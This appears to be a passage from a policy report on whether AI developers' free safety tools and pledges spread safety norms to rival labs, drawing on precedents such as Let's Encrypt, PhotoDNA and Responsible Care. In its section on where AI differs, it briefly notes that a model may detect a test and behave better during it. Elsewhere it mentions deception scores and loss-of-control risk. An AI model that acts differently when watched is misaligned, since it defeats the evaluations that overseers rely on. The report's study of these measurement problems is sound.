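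Many domains that obtained a free certificate from Let's Encrypt did not use it. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) reported that only 54 percent of domains used the certificates they had obtained. Counting certificates in that first year would therefore have overstated the number of protected sites by almost a factor of two.

### How much the browser warnings did

Encrypted pages rose from 39 percent of page loads worldwide to more than 80 percent in the four years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate, according to ISRG (2019), the nonprofit that runs it. Google also encouraged encryption. It had favoured HTTPS sites in its search rankings since 2014, and on 31 January 2017 its Chrome browser began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords as "Not secure". Josh Aas, who directs Let's Encrypt, told Threatpost that the project couldn't take all the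 credit.

Cloudflare, a company that sells web security, puts the encrypted share at 51.9 percent on the day of that Chrome change. The share had grown by about 0.8 percentage points a month between the first certificate and the change, and it grew by about 0.9 points a month after the change until ISRG's report. Adoption was already rising quickly, so the warning didn't start the trend. But Google had announced the warning the previous September, and the easiest sites had presumably moved first, so it may well have kept growth from slowing.

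Other certificate suppliers also account for part of the rise in encryption. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 sites that stayed popular from 2015 to 2019. The number without encryption fell by 41,780, from 62,142 to 20,362. Only 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt in 2019, so at least 11,500 of those that switched to encryption had a certificate from another supplier.

A 2015 White House order requiring federal agencies to move their public sites to HTTPS had a clearer effect. 18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) credits the order with raising HTTPS use from a clear minority of executive-branch domains to a clear majority, which put the government ahead of the private sector. Companies could get the same free certificates, so the order probably explains much of the government's lead.

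*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of browsing in Chrome reached 95 to 99 percent around 2020 and has barely moved since. Many of the companies still without encryption could switch without much difficulty but had never given it any attention. To increase the pressure on them, Google planned to have Chrome ask permission before a user's first visit to any unencrypted public site, starting in October 2026.

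The organizations that shared the technology gained a safer web for their own users and customers. They gave up little, since none of the main founders relied on selling certificates for income.

### PhotoDNA and the terrorism database

Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known child sexual abuse images. The software shrinks a picture, converts it to greyscale, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. The resulting list of numbers, called a hash, stays nearly the same when someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format. A platform can compare each upload's hash with those of known abuse images and flag close matches.

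Microsoft donated PhotoDNA, which uses hashes to detect known child sexual abuse images, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of such images. Microsoft also lets qualifying organisations use it free. The donation saved engineering work, but the shared list of hashes was more valuable. Possessing the images is a crime, so a start-up could hardly assemble its own collection to match against, whatever its budget.

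Large platforms took several years to adopt the tool, with Facebook doing so in 2011 and Twitter in 2013. In 2015 Microsoft added a hosted version for companies that couldn't install the software themselves. US law requires providers to report abuse images they find but doesn't require them to search. In 2019 Facebook filed about 15.9 million of the roughly 17 million reports the center received, while Apple filed 205. The totals depend on what a service does and how many people use it, but such a wide gap suggests that a company could meet its legal duty without searching for abuse images. Microsoft gained a tool for its own services and the goodwill of police and child-protection groups. It gave up little commercially by sharing the tool, because platforms don't compete on how well they detect abuse.

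Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube then applied the idea to terrorist material. They announced a shared database of hashes in December 2016 and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism the next year. When one member finds a propaganda video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and the others can look for copies on their own services. Each member decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. The database held about 300,000 hashes in 2020.

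A platform that wants to join must ban terrorist content in its terms of service, be able to receive and act on reports, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. Small platforms can meet these conditions because they concern conduct, whereas the Frontier Model Forum requires members to have a frontier model. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism also mentors small applicants until they qualify.

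European governments were threatening legislation when the companies founded the forum, which let them show that they were already acting. In 2021 the EU adopted a rule that gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. Critics object that outsiders can't inspect the database, and that companies and governments disagree far more about what counts as terrorism than about what counts as child abuse. There seems to be no public study of whether small platforms remove more terrorist material after they join.

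### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has been scrutinised much more closely. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, started it in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found that these codes emerged only in industries that the public and government distrusted.

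Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and the association held workshops where they could learn from one another. This lowered the cost of finding out what to do. Each company still paid for its own filters and new equipment, set its own targets and graded its own progress. The programme did not require outsiders to check the grades. When King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

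They used a government register in which US factories must report their toxic emissions, and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Their comparison had three steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its danger. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, because companies must take emergency action after spilling one pound of the first but 5,000 pounds of the second.
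2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry in that year. A plant that emitted more than predicted was dirtier than its peers.
3. They combined the plants of each firm and measured how much the firm improved from one year to the next, then compared members with non-members.

Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than others in their branch of the industry. They also improved more slowly than their peers. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, and its progress sped up after 1990. King and Lenox found that this faster progress came from non-members, as members continued at roughly their old pace.

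King and Lenox advised caution about any claim that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier at the start. To account for such lasting differences, King and Lenox also ran a test that relies on firms whose membership changed. In that test, the members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. However, membership only grew from 130 firms to 160, so the test had few changes to measure.

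Later work by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, published in 2013, supports part of this finding and complicates the rest. Using data up to 2001 and correcting for the fact that firms chose whether to join, they estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted emissions by about 16 percent relative to similar plants. In a separate analysis, they estimated that it lowered the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Shared advice may be enough when following it also protects the company itself.

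When members don't fear punishment, poor performers can join a programme to hide among better ones, and members can stop trying once they have the label. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both problems among the main obstacles to self-regulation. The association later made outside certification a condition of membership. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King notes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

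### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and all of them joined. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch the staff at work and grade the plant. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting. The institute also circulates reports of equipment failures and near misses, so a company can learn from a fault at another company's plant before the same fault occurs at its own.

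Several outside forces give these reviews weight. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Under federal law, every reactor owner may have to contribute to the damages from a serious accident at any other reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the commission its own assessment, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

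The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in 1994 that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He based this on a detailed history of the institute, and he had no non-members to compare with members because every nuclear power company belonged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute's peer reviews.

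US reactors also became more productive, going from about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 to 88 percent in 2000. Consolidation and better fuel management contributed, but a plant with fewer faults also spends less time shut down, so safe operation and profit often went together. Most of the companies were also regional monopolies during the institute's early years, so they lost no customers by telling another utility how to prevent a valve from sticking.

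### Help for nuclear rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War, although they had much stronger reasons to keep secrets from each other than competing companies do. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. American officials described the idea openly in 1962, hoping that the Soviet Union would fit similar locks. They gave up little by sharing it, and doing so made an accidental or unauthorised launch against their own country less likely.

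Washington was not always so willing to share. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, attributes this mixed record largely to how complex the devices were. A simple device can be copied from a description, but a complex one has to fit the design of a particular weapon. Engineers from both countries then need to work together for years, partly because much of what they know is not written down, and they won't do that until they trust each other.

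The history fits this argument fairly well. A speech was enough to convey the basic idea of a lock for nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories had close working relationships, and the United States helped Russia protect its nuclear material. When Chinese scientists asked about locks in the same decade, the United States declined to help. It later paid for training and equipment to guard Pakistan's arsenal but held back the most advanced locks. Politics could also explain the refusals, since American officials feared revealing weapon designs and faced accusations of Chinese spying. With so few cases, the two explanations are hard to separate.

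*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as eager to resume collaboration, so a lack of Chinese interest was not the obstacle. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement there. Experts from both sides still met at the centre in July 2026.

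### Whether lower cost is enough

The table compares the cases, with the two image-matching schemes in separate rows.

| Case | Main cost that fell | Uptake | Other pressure | Sharer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | Price, installation and renewal | Very wide within four years, especially among small sites | Browser warnings, search rankings, an order to US agencies | A safer web for its users |
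| PhotoDNA | Engineering and a lawful list of known images | Large platforms over several years; very uneven use | Duty to report, public disgust | Goodwill and a tool for its own services |
| Terrorism database | Finding copies of known material | Large platforms first, then some small ones | Threat of European laws | Evidence of action to show governments |
| Responsible Care | Learning what to do | All members on paper; no faster cut in emissions | Public distrust, but no penalties at first | Protection of a shared reputation |
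| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Learning from other plants' faults | Every US nuclear company | Regulator, insurer, shared liability | Fewer accidents and shutdowns |
| Nuclear weapon security | Inventing and testing safeguards | Depended on the technology and on trust | No outside enforcer | Lower risk of an accidental war |

This record may mean that lower cost is enough only where an outside requirement or sanction already exists. Responsible Care and the nuclear institute fit that reading, and King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". PhotoDNA also fits, since the law left a gap that some companies used.

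Let's Encrypt is the main exception. Most private websites had no legal duty to encrypt, and millions adopted HTTPS before browsers marked unencrypted sites as unsafe. The free service removed nearly all of the cost, and encryption did not require a shop to turn customers away, so under the decision rule even a small benefit could exceed the remaining cost. The Soviet Union had no outside enforcer either, but it had its own reasons to prevent an unauthorized or mistaken launch.

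A narrower claim fits all the cases better: cheap tools can be enough when complying costs little else or when the user gets most of the benefit. When compliance stays expensive and mainly protects other people, as with cutting chemical emissions or adding AI safeguards that delay launches or turn customers away, an outside requirement seems to be necessary. Five cases chosen for their fame can't prove this, and Responsible Care is an imperfect test because it never made pollution equipment cheaper.

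### Where AI differs

AI safety tools go out of date much faster than image-matching tools. Platforms still use PhotoDNA more than fifteen years after its release, because an old photograph doesn't change. New attacks can defeat an AI classifier within a year, and a challenger's next model may need new tests. Donating a tool once is therefore less useful in AI than it was for image matching. Let's Encrypt is the better precedent, because it renews each certificate automatically and has a permanent staff.

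AI safety is also harder for outsiders to measure. Mirian and colleagues checked the encryption of a million websites in a day. King and Lenox could use emissions reports that factories had to file by law, but they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable register, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it. A challenger could therefore adopt a safety norm only on paper, as some chemical companies apparently did, with less risk of being noticed.

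Finally, sharing AI safety tools may help a competitor. A free certificate didn't help anyone build a rival to Mozilla's browser, and a utility in Ohio couldn't take customers from one in Georgia. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws the parallel with nuclear locks and warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. It suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. That would protect a leader's secrets, but Responsible Care also shared mostly management advice, and its members' emissions fell no faster as a result.

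## Checking whether challengers took up the norms

AI has no counterpart to the emissions register that King and Lenox used, so most evidence of uptake has to come from what challengers choose to publish. Some of that evidence is very weak, such as a million downloads of a leader's safety tool. A rival's postponed launch would be stronger evidence of the leader's influence, because the rival gives up much more by postponing a launch than by downloading a tool.

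### A ladder of uptake

The kinds of evidence below run from weakest to strongest. A challenger can reach each one without reaching the next.

1. Downloads show only that a person or an automated system fetched the tool. Nobody has to promise to use it for anything.
2. A public pledge puts a company's name to a norm. The company can sign before it has any tests or safety staff, and its products can stay exactly as they were.
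3. Use in a product means that the company pays to run the tool. But it can add a classifier or a watermark after it has decided to launch, and it may never publish how well the tool works.
4. Results in a release document, such as the model card that many developers publish with a new model, let outsiders see a score. The company can still launch whatever the score is. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model card in August, so the card alone can't show that the tests affected the launch.
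5. A release that a company delays or changes because of a result shows that the company accepted a cost to follow the norm.

Only the last of these fully counts as uptake, defined as use in a challenger's own release decisions. It is also the evidence companies have most reason to hide. A company that announced it had postponed a model for being too helpful with pathogens would alarm its customers and tell attackers which model to steal. Public evidence therefore probably understates what careful companies do, while pledges are easy to find because companies sign them to be seen.

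For the same reason, a developer's silence has to count as unknown, not as a no. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, the Chinese developer that now calls itself Z.ai, had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety tests. But Zhipu gave no details of those tests, so their quality is unknown. It also told the institute in a survey that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release, which does count as a no.

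### The Seoul commitments

The best-documented pledge dates from May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They committed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025 (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Five of the eight challengers considered here signed: Meta, xAI, Mistral, Cohere and Zhipu.

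Four more companies joined later, making 20. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, and the other nine followed afterwards. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had not published one: Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

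Zhipu and the French company Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, which was a summit in Paris.

Publishing a framework is a modest achievement too, because the signatories decided what to put in it. METR looked for nine elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, a schedule for testing and conditions for halting a release. Meta's framework had all nine and xAI's had six. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, had four: security, safeguards, accountability and updates. METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework and no conditions for stopping deployment or development, so the company could follow it fully without ever having to delay a model.

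A written condition does not guarantee that a company will act on it. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an international scientific review of AI safety, notes that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed".

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The lists may differ because the declaration stayed open to new signatures.

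Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the next day that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed. Two challengers had therefore endorsed a set of norms before one of the leaders did. This doesn't mean that Mistral is more careful than Google, which has published a framework and detailed test results, because a pledge can be only loosely related to what a company does.

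The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Users can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, which matters for Mistral because it publishes many of its models. The developers acknowledged this problem in the declaration but didn't commit to any particular remedy. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. The Canadian outlet BetaKit pointed out that nobody had explained how signatories would enforce it.

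The Paris Call could produce stronger evidence, because its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. If Mistral's or Cohere's next model comes with results from that repository, the pledge will have led to something outsiders can check. Otherwise, readers can at least ask about that specific promise.

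### Commitments in China

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* points to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, on how closely these commitments mirror the Seoul ones. The Chinese commitments include testing models for severe threats and being open about what models can do. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul, have therefore endorsed much the same norms as Western developers.

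Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risks. A model below both can be released with routine monitoring, while one past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model passes a red line, the framework calls for a halt to development or deployment. The laboratory applied the framework to a range of recent models and placed none past a red line.

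Such a framework could save a Chinese developer much of the work of writing its own. The laboratory has tested other companies' models, but this doesn't show that those companies adopted the framework, since the tests didn't require them to. By June 2026, almost a year after publication, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. These companies may use the Shanghai framework internally, but none of them appears to have said so.

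### Eight challengers

The table applies the ladder to eight named challengers. Six of the rows rely on the Future of Life Institute's review of model cards and technical reports, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. A later release could change any row. Cohere's row comes mainly from METR's review. The framework column shows how many of METR's nine elements each framework had in December 2025.

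| Challenger and model | Pledges | Own framework | Shared tests cited, and for what | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | Seoul; White House Accord | Yes, 9 of 9 | Cybench for hacking; MLE-Bench for automating AI research | Reported results; a partial case of a changed release |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Seoul; safety chapter of the EU Code; White House Accord through SpaceX | Yes, 6 of 9 | WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test for biology; WMDP and Cybench for hacking; MASK for deception | Reported results |
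| Cohere | Seoul; EU Code; Paris Call | Yes, 4 of 9 | Unknown | Pledge and framework |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Seoul; EU Code; Paris Call | None published | Unknown | Pledge |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | Seoul; Chinese commitments | None published | CyberGym, but as a measure of skill | Pledge |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Chinese commitments | None published | Unknown | Pledge |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Chinese commitments | None published | Unknown | Pledge |
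| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of these tests did not come from leaders. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, came mainly from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, as did MASK. University researchers made Cybench and CyberGym, which test whether a model can break into practice systems or find flaws in real software. Only MLE-Bench came from a leader, OpenAI. xAI also reported a test of sycophancy whose maker the institute doesn't record. Free tests have evidently reached some challengers' release documents, mostly thanks to nonprofits and universities.

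The institute's entries on risk testing for these six companies don't mention Petri, Gemma Scope or any leader's free classifier. The entries are summaries, so they may omit such a tool even if a company used it.

Zhipu's use of CyberGym shows why a test's purpose matters. In its technical report, Zhipu gives GLM-5 a CyberGym score of 43.2 percent for finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. A safety team could treat that score as a warning, but Zhipu presented it as an achievement, and the institute did not count it as risk assessment. A simple search for test names in model cards would have counted it.

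xAI reported its results as risk assessment, but they don't seem to have affected the release. Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor on both deception and manipulation, and xAI released it anyway. A worse score can still fall within xAI's permissive limit on MASK, so this needn't break the company's own rule. The institute's complaint is broader: it found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

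Meta's release of Muse Spark is the closest example of a release that changed because of a test. Meta rated the model as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, then released it with safeguards that it judged sufficient to bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". One public document reports both the result and the release decision. But Meta would probably have added some safeguards whatever the result. The institute also doesn't name the tests behind the rating, so a shared tool may have played no part. It is also doubtful that Meta counts as a challenger, since it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and completed its external tests before using the model widely inside the company, whereas OpenAI completed its external tests of GPT-5.5 after wide internal use.

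### Inferring cause

A challenger that reports results from a leader's free test might have done the same work without it, so the report alone doesn't establish that sharing the test changed what the challenger did. Three comparisons can help show whether it did.

An evaluator can start by comparing the challenger's practice before and after the tool came out. If three model cards reported no tests for deception, and the fourth reported some after a free suite appeared, the timing is consistent with the suite having prompted the change. But much else changes in the months between two models, including laws, staff and what competitors publish, and any of these could also explain the new tests.

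One can allow for some of this by also looking at a norm for which nobody released a free tool. Let A be the number of challengers that follow the norm with a free tool and B the number that follow the norm without one. The estimated effect of the tool is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose, as an invented example, that two of ten challengers tested for deception before a free test suite was released, and six did a year later. Over the same year, the number running trials with human volunteers, for which no free tool exists, rose from two to five. Deception testing gained four challengers and volunteer trials gained three, so the estimated effect of the suite is one extra challenger. This assumes that the two norms would have spread equally fast without the suite, which is doubtful because leaders tend to build tools for norms that are already becoming popular. If deception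 testing was already spreading faster, even an estimate of one is too high.

It also helps to ask what the challenger would have done without the release. If it had already announced its plans, had a similar tool of its own or faced an approaching legal deadline, that suggests the release made little difference. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* provides a baseline for this comparison. For most of the safety measures it examined in the draft Code, it found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies, which were therefore already describing practices that the Code would later ask for. This baseline is more informative about large developers, which publish such documents, than about a small entrant that has published nothing.

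The Seoul commitments provide an example of persuasive evidence. Six signatories (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI) published frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. The European duties on general-purpose models didn't apply until August, although the companies knew they were coming. The pledge's deadline therefore probably caused some companies to publish a framework, or at least to publish it sooner. Free guidance on writing frameworks from METR and the Frontier Model Forum can't explain why 12 signatories published one and the others didn't, because all of them could use it.

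### Meta and a free test of AI research

Meta's use of MLE-Bench is the best case for applying all three comparisons, because the test came from a leader and the results appear in a release document. OpenAI published MLE-Bench in October 2024. It contains 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and measures how often an AI agent would have won a medal. A model that does well might be able to speed up the development of its successors, perhaps so much that no one could check them in time. OpenAI used 30 of the contests to assess that risk in GPT-5.5.

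In December 2025, more than a year after OpenAI released MLE-Bench, a METR review showed that Meta's framework still covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 with a safety report that spends about 20 pages on loss of control, including whether the model could automate AI research. For that section, Meta used MLE-Bench after removing the contests from the training data and cutting off internet access so that the model couldn't look up solutions. Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower".

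Meta did change its practice, but long after MLE-Bench was released. If the cost of building a test had been the main obstacle, Meta would probably have added the new category in early 2025, when it wrote its first framework and MLE-Bench was already available.

Comparing norms with and without a free tool also doesn't support the idea that sharing tools increases uptake. Muse Spark's report gives about as much space to chemical and biological risk, where much of the expertise is expensive and private. Meta engaged four outside organisations to help, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. A company willing to pay for that work could have paid for a test of research skill. xAI had the same free access to MLE-Bench but reported nothing about automated AI research for Grok 4.1.

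Meta would probably have tested for this anyway. Besides MLE-Bench, it used AIRS-Bench, a suite of research tasks that its own scientists had built. MLE-Bench is also a popular measure of engineering skill, so Meta's developers had a commercial reason to run it.

Legal requirements are the most plausible rival explanation. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, between METR's review and the release of Muse Spark. It requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks, which include loss of control, when they deploy a new frontier model. Meta declined to sign the European Code, but the AI Act still applies to the company. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them in August 2026. The Future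 of Life Institute also links these approaching deadlines to the fuller frameworks that Meta and four other companies published.

Customer demand is a weaker explanation here. Most people who use Meta's assistant get it free and are unlikely to read a long safety report. Corporate buyers may ask for one, but no public evidence shows that they asked Meta about automated research.

Most likely, the law and the example of other leading developers led Meta to cover the risk, and MLE-Bench made the work cheaper and the results easier to compare with OpenAI's. If so, MLE-Bench was useful but did not draw a challenger into a norm. Meta could disprove this by publishing earlier plans that depended on a free test.

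### Law and customers elsewhere

Law explains only some of the other rows in the table. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter and then replaced its draft framework with a final one in August 2025, the month the European duties began. China has no binding national rule on testing for frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the three Chinese developers it reviewed published no results from such tests. A draft standard from Shanghai lists weapons development, deception and self-replication as dangerous capabilities, but its detailed testing requirements mostly cover cyberattacks.

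Mistral doesn't fit this pattern. It is based in the European Union and signed the whole Code, yet it reports no tests for dangerous capabilities in its documents for Large 3. Its models may fall outside the heavier rules, or it may have sent results to the AI Office without publishing them, as the Code allows. Mistral could be fully compliant in either case, which is another reason to record its silence as unknown.

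Customers may influence Cohere's safety priorities more than law or free tools do. METR observes that Cohere's framework concentrates on risks in particular areas of use, such as insecure code and illegally discriminatory results, rather than on catastrophes. A bank that buys a language model worries about both of these risks but probably not about pathogens. If the leaders' free tools had shaped Cohere's priorities, its framework would probably resemble theirs more closely.

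A leader could collect better evidence by offering engineers' time and computing credits to half of the small developers that apply, chosen by lot, and helping the others a year later. It would randomize this help rather than the tools because it can't withhold a public tool from a control group. Suppose 20 developers get the help and 20 wait, and that half of the first group and a fifth of the second report test results with their next model. That difference would be about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to distinguish it from chance by the usual test. With only the eight challengers in the table, divided four and four, a difference of the same size would be less than one standard error.

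## Checking what the leaders gain

A leader that gives away a safety tool can gain more than good publicity. If outsiders use the tool, the leader may also benefit from free improvements, influence over how everyone judges safety, sales of its other products and fewer accidents at other companies. Even a selfish leader therefore has some reason to make the tool useful.

### Six returns

A company can point to its published safety work when it answers sceptics. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025, the council's president said a cynic would describe Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing. Amodei's first example in reply was interpretability research, which he said Anthropic had published in full although it had no commercial value for about four years. He also said that a company that trains its model on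 written principles can tell Congress what they are. Anthropic has an interest in being heard, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei worried that imposing heavy burdens on models that aren't yet dangerous would harm the company's "place in the conversation".

There is less evidence that free tools help leaders recruit. Researchers can use a free tool to see what they could work on and to practise a company's methods before they apply. Anthropic developed Petri, its suite of behavioural tests, through its fellowship programme, which also let it see the fellows' work before deciding whether to hire them. But no leader seems to have published how many people it hired because of a free tool.

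Outside improvements are much better documented. OpenAI said it released gpt-oss-safeguard, its classifier that reads a written policy, as a preview to get feedback and improve the model. ROOST had already helped in this way by testing the model before its release. OpenAI protects its own products with a closely related classifier, so finding faults in the free version may also help it fix the private one. Anthropic tests every new Claude model with Petri, so it benefits when the UK institute or anyone else makes the tests more realistic.

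A leader can also influence the standard others are judged by. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei champions a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed within a few months after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, its name for a safety framework. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. The British government was also asking companies for such policies before its November 2023 summit, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

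Tools can spread a leader's priorities in the same way. Anthropic chose Petri's original scenarios and scoring dimensions, and any company that writes a test can emphasise faults it has already worked on. OpenAI has little such influence through gpt-oss-safeguard, because users write the policy it applies. A leader could abuse this influence to raise its rivals' costs, although a free tool lowers some of those costs.

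Direct sales are probably a minor motive. Anthropic earns fees when developers run Petri with Claude as auditor and judge. But if 100 small developers each made ten full runs, they would spend a total of $190,000 to $370,000, less than the yearly salary The Future Society assumed for one red-teamer. Meta requires distributors of Llama Guard 4 to use a "Built with Llama" label, which may be worth more as advertising than such fees.

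An accident at one company can damage a whole industry, as chemical companies learned after Bhopal. Suppose that a serious accident at a challenger would cost a leader $2 billion in lost sales and new restrictions, and that a free tool lowers the yearly chance of such an accident from 2 to 1.5 percent. The tool would be worth $10 million a year to the leader. These figures are invented, and no leader appears to have published an estimate. The leader gains this only if the challenger uses the tool and the tool works.

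### Why credit can increase giving

People who pay for a public good voluntarily tend to supply too little of it, because each giver bears the whole cost of a gift but receives only part of the benefit. According to the lecture notes *7 Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), some of the good may still be provided without a government, but less than the efficient amount. In the standard treatment, *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed that voluntary provision has exactly one Nash equilibrium under weak assumptions.

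Suppose five developers all benefit from a shared safety tool. When total spending on it is G million dollars, one more dollar is worth 10/G dollars to each of them. Each developer stops giving when the total reaches $10 million, because beyond that another dollar returns it less than a dollar. At that point, another dollar would still be worth five dollars to the group. The group would do best if spending continued to $50 million, where the group's return on another dollar, 5 × 10/G, falls to one dollar.

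Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, report that if a government taxes the givers and spends the money on the same good, the givers cut their own gifts by the full amount. In the example, a government that taxed the developers $4 million and spent it on the tool would leave the total at $10 million. They also report that the total doesn't depend on how income is divided among the givers.

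These results assume that givers care only about how much of the good there is, not who provided it. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) also considers what people get from the act of giving, such as relief from guilt or social pressure, or a "warm glow". EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* adds prestige and respect, which are closer to what a company wants. In this model, all givers care about what they keep for themselves. A pure altruist also cares about the total everybody gives, an egoist about its own gift, and an impure altruist about both.

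Suppose each dollar a developer gives also earns it 50 cents' worth of goodwill. It keeps giving until 10/G + 0.5 equals 1, which raises the total from $10 million to $20 million. If the goodwill were worth 80 cents, the total would reach the efficient $50 million. A release can therefore be useful even if the developer made it to improve its reputation, and without that motive the developer might not have made it.

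Credit also makes a government's spending less likely to replace a company's. Andreoni predicted that government funding would only partly replace private giving, because givers don't see other people's gifts as equivalent to their own. For example, Anthropic gave away Petri even though the UK institute already offered free evaluation software. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic built Petri on that software and so had no reason to see the software as a replacement for Petri.

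Experiments with people only partly support the theory. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found the pattern of crowding out that impure altruism predicts, but the warm glow was weak and people gave largely out of altruism. A company that answers to investors probably puts more weight on private returns than a person giving to charity does.

The argument also requires that more useful spending earn more goodwill. If an announcement that costs $1 million earns as much goodwill as a tool that costs $20 million, a leader that wants goodwill will choose the announcement. What leaders give away therefore depends partly on whether customers, officials and journalists can tell the two apart.

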